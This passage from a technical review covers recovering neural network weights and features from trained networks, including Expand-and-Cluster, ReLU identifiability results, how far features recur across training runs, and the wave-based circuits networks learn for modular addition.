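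A ReLU student with no spare neurons usually cannot compute the target function with different weights, apart from changes in neuron order and positive scaling. Ramakrishnan proves that every one-hidden-layer ReLU network is arbitrarily close to one whose function fixes all its weights up to those changes. One exception has three neurons with input weights $(1,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, biases −2, −1 and −1, output weights of 1 and an output bias of −6. Reversing the signs of all the input weights and neuron biases and changing the output bias to −10 gives the same function. As in the 120-degree example, the input weight vectors add up to zero.

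### Finding the neurons that recur

If a student reached exactly zero loss, one could sort its neurons by hand using the catalogue. Larger students never quite reach zero loss, so their duplicates of teacher neurons are only approximate. Martinelli and colleagues instead compare neurons across students. Approximate copies of a teacher neuron should appear in nearly every student, while redundant neurons point in different directions from one student to the next.

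The procedure for one hidden layer is:

1. Train $N$ students, typically 10 or 20, from different random weights.
2. Pool their input weight vectors. If the activation function leaves the sign open, flip vectors where necessary so that a chosen coordinate is always positive.
3. Group nearby vectors by hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. For ReLU, closeness depends only on the angle.
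4. Keep clusters that contain at least a set fraction of $N$ vectors, and discard those whose vectors are poorly aligned.
5. Replace each remaining cluster with one neuron, taken from the student with the lowest loss. Fit any missing linear part by regression and fine-tune the result.

Cluster size is the number of neurons in a cluster, so several duplicates from one student can make a direction look more widespread across students than it is. The number of distinct students in the cluster is better evidence of recurrence.

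### The 150 synthetic teachers

Random teacher directions are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, which makes them fairly easy to learn. Martinelli and colleagues built harder teachers by drawing each input weight from −1, 0 and 1 and each bias from five evenly spaced values. As a result, many neurons have parallel creases, and the functions resemble checkerboards. They made ten teachers for each combination of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 inputs and 2, 4 or 8 neurons, and trained each student on 30,000 inputs. They used the first activation function in the table above, so both the sign and the length of each neuron's weight vector could be determined.

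Students as wide as the teacher often got stuck. For one teacher with four neurons and four inputs, none of 20 such students fitted it perfectly. Students with 8, 16 or 32 neurons all led to a reconstructed network with exactly four neurons and an error at the limit of machine precision.

With students four times as wide as the teacher, the method recovered 118 of the 150 teachers. It also found the right number of neurons for 111 of these, and at most four too many for the other seven. It failed mostly on teachers with many neurons per input dimension. For teachers with eight neurons and two inputs, training was so slow that the loss was still falling after more than a day.

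### Networks trained on images

The next teachers were networks with one hidden layer, trained to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small color photographs (CIFAR-10). The students were again four times as wide and were trained to reproduce the teachers' numerical outputs. The table shows eight of the 15 teachers, with average cosine distances converted to angles. The first activation function is the same as in the synthetic experiments.

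| Images | Activation function | Teacher neurons | Extra neurons | Typical angle to the teacher neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softplus + sigmoid | 256 | 1% | 1.2° |
| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 4% | 0.9° |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 12% | 1.7° |
| Fashion-MNIST | tanh | 64 | 11% | 0.6° |
| Fashion-MNIST | softplus | 64 | 28% | 3.1° |
| CIFAR-10 | softplus + sigmoid | 64 | 0% | 5.7° |
| CIFAR-10 | softplus | 64 | 6% | 9.6° |
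| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 92% | 4.0° |

Martinelli and colleagues summarize the overhead as less than 10 percent. That is true of 10 of the 15 teachers, and the ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10 is a clear exception. Average distances can also obscure a single neuron that wasn't recovered. In a more detailed table for a softplus network trained on MNIST, the worst of the 64 teacher neurons is about 71 degrees from its match and accounts for nearly all of the average distance.

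The students do not need the teacher's own training data. A teacher trained on digits was recovered about as well when the students were trained on its outputs for pictures of clothing, with 11 percent extra neurons and a typical angle of 1.2 degrees. But the inputs have to vary, because agreement between students cannot show how the teacher responds to an input that never changes. The corner pixels of MNIST images are almost always the same, so training does not move the weights attached to them. Martinelli and colleagues left uninformative pixels like these out of the comparison.

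For deeper teachers, the later layers of a student align only at extremely low losses. Martinelli and colleagues therefore recover one layer at a time, freeze it and train new students for the remaining layers. When they applied this to an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 30 neurons, the recovered network had four extra neurons, all in the last hidden layer. Its error was about a thousand times lower than that of similar-sized networks trained from random weights. They also report good preliminary results for convolutional layers.

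### Where the method becomes hard to use

The main obstacle is that the students must reach a very low loss, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. The method also needs the teacher's numerical outputs, not just its chosen class, and it is unclear how many inputs are enough or which ones are informative. Biases are harder to recover than directions, so Martinelli and colleagues retrain them instead of reading them off the clusters. Applying the method to modern networks with residual connections, which carry signals past layers, would require further analysis of symmetries.

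A student can also contain neurons that only look redundant. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that training often leads to pairs of neurons whose input weights become nearly equal while their output weights grow in opposite directions. Suppose two neurons receive $z+0.01u$ and $z-0.01u$, where $u$ is another weighted sum of the inputs, and have output weights 50 and −50. Together they compute

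$$50\,\sigma(z+0.01u)-50\,\sigma(z-0.01u)\approx u\,\sigma'(z).$$

This is a gated linear unit, which multiplies $u$ by $\sigma'(z)$. The pair would look like a zero-type group in the catalogue, and merging the two neurons by adding their output weights would delete a working part of the network.

### When a function determines the weights

Any method of this kind can recover only what the teacher's function determines. Héctor Sussmann in 1992 and Charles Fefferman in 1994 gave conditions under which the function of a network with a sigmoid-like activation determines its weights, up to the usual symmetries. Under Fefferman's conditions, which apply to tanh networks, the function also determines the architecture.

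*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) points out that two ReLU networks can compute the same function with different numbers of layers. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x))$ has two hidden layers and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has one, but both equal 0 when $x$ is below 0, $x$ when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is above 1. Recovering a ReLU network's weights therefore requires knowing or assuming its depth.

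Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that for any fixed architecture whose input and hidden layers all have width at least two, there are networks whose function determines their weights uniquely, up to the order and scaling of neurons. The same holds for all networks close enough to these. They also construct networks in which no neuron can be removed but the weights are still not unique.

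Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, show how this can happen with two hidden layers. Suppose the only second-layer neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-1\big).$$

The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1)$ is zero unless $x_1$ exceeds 1, so the first neuron's crease at $x_1=0$ does not appear in the output. Replacing $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+0.5)$ and −1 with −1.5 gives the same function.

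When the first hidden layer is no wider than the input, Gegenfurtner and colleagues can tell from the signs of the second layer's weights and biases whether a typical network is identifiable. Their bounds imply that 99.0 to 99.5 percent of weight settings are identifiable with ten neurons in each hidden layer, but only 62 to 82 percent with three. These percentages apply to weights drawn uniformly from a ball and may differ for trained networks. A network can have several redundant descriptions even when each pair of consecutive layers has only one, so checking layers in pairs is not enough.

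### Agreement between runs as evidence

Expand-and-Cluster gives a reason to trust a direction more if it recurs across independently trained networks. A student that matches the teacher perfectly has to contain the teacher's neurons, at least up to sign and scale, but its redundant neurons can point anywhere. Comparing ten students is usually enough to tell the two kinds of neuron apart, which can't be done with only one. Where the recurring directions could be checked against the teacher's weights, most were correct.

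Theiss and colleagues make the first half of this argument precise for ReLU. They call a line essential if the contributions of the neurons on it do not cancel, so that the function has a crease there. Every network that the catalogue's changes can produce from a given network has at least one neuron on each of the original's essential lines. A linear target has no essential lines, so a network can fit it exactly with every neuron 60 degrees off.

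A close match is also stronger evidence in high dimensions, because random neurons there almost never point in nearly the same direction.

Agreement between runs need not come from a true feature, however. Independent runs differ in their random weights but usually share their data, architecture, loss and training procedure, and any of these can push every run toward the same wrong direction. With two perpendicular ReLU teacher neurons and small initial weights, all student neurons point along the bisector during the plateau, so ten students stopped there would agree perfectly on a direction 45 degrees from either teacher neuron. In the dataset with three examples, early alignment brings students of every width to the same wrong direction, and they stay there.

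Expand-and-Cluster guards against both errors by requiring a loss close to zero. This is easy to check when a teacher generates noiseless labels. With real data, nobody knows how low the loss could go, so a shared failure is harder to recognize.

Even networks that fit the target perfectly can agree because of their training instead of the target, as they do for the linear target when the initial weights are small. In a similar example from Theiss and colleagues, networks that compute the same function can have very different patterns of similarity between their responses to inputs, but under certain conditions, those with the smallest total squared weights all have the same pattern. In that pattern, each feature's weight reflects its contribution to the function, so a shared bias can also make a representation more informative.

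A better test would therefore vary the width, initial scale and input data as well as the random seed. Directions that persist across these changes are stronger candidates for true features. For the linear target, the agreement disappears when students start with larger weights, which shows that it depended on the initialization.

### Repeated features in language models

Researchers have also looked for recurring features in language models, where there is no known teacher network to check the features against. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a counterpart that consistently responded to the same inputs, but these usually had clear interpretations. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that over 80 percent of such neurons were still universal at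 later stages of training. It also found that removing them significantly worsened the models' predictions, which is evidence that these neurons matter that recurrence alone does not provide.

Other work compares sparse autoencoders, which express a network's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers retrain only the dictionary, so agreement between dictionaries is evidence about one network's activations but not about whether a retrained network would have the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 percent of the roughly 131,000 features in a dictionary for Llama 3 8B recurred across random seeds.

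The share depends heavily on dictionary size. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), it fell from 91.8 percent with 512 features to 54.5 percent with 32,768. It should also be compared with the level expected by chance. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports an average best-match cosine of 0.237 between runs, barely above the 0.214 for random dictionaries. However, 2.7 percent of the features had a cosine above 0.5, and no random pair did.

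A feature that doesn't recur across training runs may still reflect something real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 layer with different seeds. On average, a feature had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about three quarters of the other runs. Features that almost always recurred carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next token.

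The features that almost never recurred still spanned similar subspaces in different runs. Some overlap is unsurprising, because these subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60 percent of the whole space. A synthetic test with known features gives better evidence. In that test, the autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the individual directions, much as quadratic students do.

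*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) questions whether a network has a single correct decomposition. It compares transcoders, which are sparse replacements for a model's layers, with its own method, which splits a model's weights into components. Transcoders trained with their usual loss agreed much better across seeds than the paper's method did. The paper still treats faithfulness to the network's computation as more important than agreement, because a method can give the same answer every time and be wrong about how the network works.

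## Modular addition, a task whose useful features are known

In most of the earlier cases, a teacher network with known weights generated the labels. Modular addition has no teacher network, but researchers can use the mathematics of the task to identify a family of features to look for in the trained neurons.

The task is to add two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ between 0 and $p-1$ and keep the remainder after dividing by $p$. Hours on a clock add this way, with $p=12$. Most experiments use a prime $p$. The network receives each number as a one-hot vector, which has $p$ entries, all zero except a 1 in the position of that number. Any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so the inputs don't show that 4 comes after 3. The network outputs $p$ scores, one for each possible answer, and the highest score is its prediction.

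With these inputs, a hidden neuron computes $\sigma(u(a)+v(b))$, where $u$ and $v$ are lists of $p$ weights. A direction in input space is therefore a function on the numbers from 0 to $p-1$.

### Why waves are natural building blocks

Any list of $p$ weights (for odd $p$) is the sum of a constant and $(p-1)/2$ waves of the form $\cos(2\pi ka/p+\phi)$, where $k$ is the frequency and $\phi$ the phase. Adding 1 to $a$ shifts the correct answer by 1, and a shift changes a wave's phase but not its frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces the waves in trained networks to this symmetry. The data statistics that drive the main part of the gradient are cyclic shifts, so different frequencies evolve almost independently.

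Waves also turn addition into rotation. Take $p=5$ and the sum $3+4$, whose remainder is 2. At frequency 1, each number $a$ becomes an angle of $72a$ degrees, so 3 and 4 become 216 and 288 degrees. Their total is 504 degrees, which is the same angle as 144 degrees, the angle for 2. A network can score each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
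|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

Each frequency alone already gives the right answer the highest score, and together they give all the wrong answers the same low score.

To compute these scores, a neuron has to multiply a wave in $a$ by a wave in $b$. Squaring their sum does this, because $(\cos\omega a+\cos\omega b)^2$ contains the product $2\cos\omega a\cos\omega b$, which equals $\cos\omega(a+b)+\cos\omega(a-b)$. A useful neuron has the same frequency for both inputs, because the product of two waves with different frequencies contains no wave in $a+b$.

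The cosine and sine at each frequency span a plane in the $p$-dimensional space of weights, and the phase determines a direction within that plane. Recovery here means that each active neuron's weight vector lies in one of these planes, whatever its phase. Subspace recovery is no longer informative, because the planes together span every direction except the constant one. For $p=23$, a random weight vector, excluding its constant component, has on average 1/11 of its squared length in each plane.

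### How researchers found the waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, that had learned addition modulo 113. It had one layer with 512 ReLU neurons and was trained with weight decay on 30 percent of all input pairs. The network memorized those pairs early but answered the rest correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

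The learned vectors for the 113 numbers had substantial weight at only six of the 56 frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of those. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variance in each neuron's activity. Replacing the activity of these neurons with the fitted waves raised the loss by only 3 percent.

Nanda and colleagues also removed frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. This is stronger evidence than the fit to the waves alone because it shows that the network's answers depend on these frequencies.

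One frequency would be enough in principle to identify the right answer, but the right answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the scores from both frequencies clearly separates it from the right answer.

The loss was again a poor measure of what the neurons were computing. The wave mechanism formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the training and test losses hardly changed. The test loss dropped only afterwards, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

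### How single-frequency neurons produce the right answer

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simpler network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, trained on every input pair for $p=23$. Each neuron had one dominant frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared. If a neuron's input wave had phase $\phi$, its output wave had the same frequency and phase $2\phi$. The phases of neurons with the same frequency were spread evenly around the circle.

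With a quadratic activation, one can calculate what such a neuron adds to the score of answer $c$. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$\cos^2\!\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\,\big[\cos\omega(a+b-c)+2\cos(\omega c+2\phi)+\cos(\omega(a+b+c)+4\phi)\big].$$

The first term in the bracket is largest at the right answer, whatever the phase. The other two terms depend on $\phi$ and cancel when the phases are evenly spread. With all frequencies equally represented, the total score for $c$ is, up to a constant factor, $-1$, plus $p/2$ if $c$ is the right answer, plus $p/4$ for each of $2a$ and $2b$ that equals $c$ modulo $p$. For $3+4$ modulo 5, the right answer 2 gets $1.5$, the answers 1 and 3 get $0.25$, and 0 and 4 get $-1$.

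He and colleagues then replaced the trained network's ReLU with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with $|z|$, $z^2$ and $z^4$, but fell to about 4 percent, which is chance level, with $z$ and $z^3$. When the phases are evenly spread, the linear part of ReLU cancels across neurons, so only the $|z|$ part affects the output.

The alignment is only approximate with ReLU. Even when He and colleagues started each neuron at a single frequency $k$, small waves appeared in its input weights at $3k$, $5k$ and higher odd multiples. The gradient pushes the weights toward $rk$ less strongly than toward $k$, by a factor of order $r^2$.

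### How a neuron ends up with one frequency

A randomly initialized neuron contains all frequencies. For small weights and a quadratic activation, He and colleagues show that each frequency in each neuron evolves on its own:

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D.$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the sizes of the input and output waves, and $D$ is the mismatch between the output phase and twice the input phase. Training also shrinks $D$ toward zero. The frequency that starts with large waves and a small mismatch comes to dominate.

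The growth rates contain products of two sizes, so a small initial lead grows, as it did for the overlaps with a target of degree 3. The degree is also 3 here because a neuron's effect on the scores is the product of two input weights, which come from the squaring, and one output weight.

The same researchers later proved that, with probability 1, this competition makes every neuron converge to a single frequency (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*). The theorem assumes a quadratic activation, the complete addition table, random initial weights and weight vectors kept at length 1. It also relies on an approximation of training that holds while the scores are small. The theorem extends to other finite groups, where objects called irreducible representations take the place of frequencies.

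For modular addition, each frequency is equally likely to dominate any given neuron, so covering all of them is another coupon collector's problem. When $p=23$, there are 11 frequencies. A network with 11 neurons would miss 3.9 of them on average, one with 30 would miss 0.6, and one with 512 would almost certainly miss none.

With ReLU, a neuron can fail to settle on any single frequency. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, constructs a one-neuron network that initially responds only to the pair $(0,0)$ and lowers the score of that pair's correct answer. Training weakens the response until it reaches zero, at which point the gradient is also zero and the weights stop changing. The final weights form a spike at the number 0. A spike contains every frequency equally, so for $p=113$ each frequency holds less than 2 percent of the non-constant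 squared length. Nearby starting points also fail to settle on one frequency, so this outcome has positive probability.

The result rules out the claim that training always gives a ReLU neuron a single frequency. However, one neuron could not solve the task anyway, and a neuron that never responds contributes nothing in a wider network.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

The competition within neurons does not explain the order in which a whole network acquires its features. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, describe this for two-layer networks that start with very small weights and train on the squared error. They divide the neurons into active ones, which affect the output, and dormant ones, which are still too small to matter. Training then alternates between two steps:

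1. **Dormant neurons align.** Each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility, which is the correlation between its output and the current error. The loss stays on a plateau. The neurons also grow, faster if their utility is higher, until one is large enough to become active.
2. **Active neurons fit.** The active neurons adjust together until they have reduced the loss as far as they can. What remains of the error defines a new utility for the dormant neurons.

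For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent 0 with any chosen vector, rather than a one-hot vector, and represent the other numbers by cyclically shifting its entries. The network has to output the vector for $a+b$. With this encoding, some frequencies can be stronger in the inputs than others. Let $s_k$ be the strength of frequency $k$, defined as the size of its Fourier coefficient. The highest utility a neuron can reach at that frequency is proportional to $s_k^3$, so the dormant neurons move toward the strongest frequency and grow fastest there.

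Kunin and colleagues simplify the second step by assuming that a group of neurons with this frequency becomes active at once. Six neurons are enough to fit the frequency completely, which lowers the loss by $s_k^2/p$. The new utility has the same form as the old one with that frequency removed, so the process repeats with the next strongest frequency.

An experiment tested this with $p=20$, 18 neurons and an input vector made of frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5 respectively. The network learned the frequencies in that order. According to the formula, learning them reduces the loss by 76, 19 and 5 percent of its initial value. The lower bound on the waiting time grows eightfold each time the strength halves.

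In this example, the utility has a local maximum at frequency 3, although Kunin and colleagues state that it has none except at the strongest frequency. A neuron entirely at frequency 3 has 0.125 of the maximum utility. Moving 1 percent of its squared length to frequency 1 lowers this to 0.124, so the neuron stays at frequency 3. The exception is narrow, because a neuron with about 1.5 percent or more of its squared length at frequency 1 moves to that frequency. Neurons at the weaker frequency also grow more slowly, so the predicted order can still hold.

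With ordinary one-hot inputs, all frequencies have the same strength, so the formula does not order them. The random initial weights must then determine the order, as in the results of He and colleagues.

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the framework to sequences of more than two elements, where networks again learn features in order of importance. Kunin and colleagues note that the framework covers only two-layer networks and that loss curves in practice do not always have visible steps.

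### Different networks use different frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained the same transformer from five random seeds. All five networks used waves, but the frequencies differed:

| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency appears in more than two runs. Three appear in two runs, compared with about 2.8 expected if each network's frequencies were random. A method that keeps only the features found in most runs would discard every frequency in the table, even though each network depended on the frequencies it had learned.

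When $p$ is prime, the task cannot favor one frequency over another, because multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor $m$ preserves all sums, since $ma+mb = m(a+b)$, but turns frequency $k$ into frequency $mk$. Runs can therefore learn different frequencies while still learning waves from the same family, so a comparison between runs has to look for the family instead of particular frequencies.

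The number of frequencies a network uses also depends on its architecture. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier work found that networks with one hidden layer used all available frequencies, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Networks with the same features may still combine them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that both begin by placing the numbers on a circle. The Clock, which Nanda and colleagues had described, adds the two angles. The Pizza averages the two points and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint.

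The midpoint is a less reliable guide than the sum of the angles. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the center. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, although the two sums, 8 and 10, differ. This weakness appears in the scores:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\omega(a+b-c),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\Big|\cos\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\omega(a+b-c).$$

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had standard attention, which lets a network weight its inputs differently from case to case, and the other always weighted them equally. In the equal-attention network, they kept one circle at a time and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance and the Clock formula 75 percent. In the standard-attention network, the scores of correct answers depended much less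 on $a-b$, as the Clock formula predicts.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are two different algorithms. They took the models that Zhong and colleagues had released and grouped the neurons by frequency. In both models, the inputs to each group formed the same filled disc, with two dimensions explaining over 99 percent of the variance. Adding two points on a circle, as the Pizza does, produces this pattern. They conclude that the Clock does not occur naturally in such networks.

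The two sets of measurements are compatible. Zhong and colleagues compared mainly the networks' outputs and gradients, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the inputs to the first layer of neurons. Those inputs can have the same geometry in two networks whose output scores depend on $a-b$ to different degrees. Whether two such networks use the same algorithm depends on how much detail the description of an algorithm should include.

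### When several decompositions compute the same function

A network can also solve modular addition without waves. A ReLU neuron with a weight of ½ for one particular $a$, ½ for one particular $b$, and −1 for all other numbers is active only for that pair, and its output weights can raise the score of the right answer. A network with $p^2$ such neurons, one for each pair, is a lookup table.

A result of Kunin and colleagues implies that six quadratic neurons per frequency are enough to compute the same scores as the lookup table, apart from a constant that does not affect the prediction. This takes 12 neurons instead of 25 for $p=5$, and 336 instead of 12,769 for $p=113$. The two networks make the same prediction on every possible input, but each neuron in the lookup table contains all frequencies equally, like Memana's spike.

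With Gaussian inputs, a ReLU network's creases reveal the lines of its neurons. Modular addition has only $p^2$ possible inputs, and the function's values at these points don't determine whether or where it has creases between them. A perfect fit therefore cannot show that a network has recovered the waves, and calling them the true features requires another reason.

Generalization distinguishes the two solutions, because a lookup table built from 30 percent of the pairs doesn't contain the sums for the rest, while a network that uses waves can compute them. Nanda and colleagues found that when data were limited, their networks did not generalize without weight decay or some other regularization, so which solution a network learned depended on training as well as on the task. Ablation shows which solution a particular network uses.

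A reasonable standard for recovery in this task is that each active neuron has one frequency, and that removing the frequencies found this way destroys the network's performance. This standard does not require any specific frequency or phase. It also does not require a particular pair of directions within a plane because, as with the quadratic student, the task does not determine one.

### What carries over to natural data

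One reason to expect similar features in networks trained on natural data is that the waves appear in many kinds of network. They appear in transformers and two-layer networks, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time. Kunin and colleagues cite work that found them in large pretrained language models doing arithmetic. Those models learned from ordinary text, so the waves do not depend on training a network only on addition.

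Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues connect their result to the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. They argue that there would be little hope of finding common patterns across large models if the hypothesis were false, and that their work removes an apparent counterexample to it. The first point is a reason to want the hypothesis to be true, and the second is only weak evidence that it is. The similarity they found is also between groups of neurons, which does not imply that single neurons match across networks.

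The alignment mechanism is a better reason for optimism. Kunin and colleagues argue that dormant neurons turn toward whatever correlates most with the remaining error, whether or not anyone knows the features in advance. If this applies to natural data, networks should find strong features before weak ones. But a direction that reduces the error quickly may not be a single feature, as with the bisector of two ReLU teacher neurons.

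Zhong and colleagues argue against recovery. They found that small changes to the architecture or initialization led networks to learn different algorithms from the same training data, including some that did not place the numbers on a circle. If such a simple task has so many solutions, we should expect even more in a language model. Their argument is somewhat weaker if the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm, but the frequencies still differ between seeds.

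The theory also depends on the symmetry of the task. Nanda and colleagues could test for waves because mathematicians already knew which functions suit cyclic shifts. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that even some other modular operations are hard to analyze because they have no known analytical algorithm. In their paper on modular addition, He and colleagues wrote that feature learning on natural data remains largely unclear because existing theories assume well-structured targets with clearly defined features.

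Ablation can still be used on larger models, because it requires only a candidate feature and a measure of performance. But modular addition had only 56 frequencies to try, and removing all but the key ones improved the network's performance. Nanda and colleagues note that their analysis took a great deal of manual effort for a network with a single task, and that larger models contain more circuits for much harder tasks. Those models have no complete list of candidate features, so ablation can show that a network uses a direction but cannot rule out a better description of the same computation.
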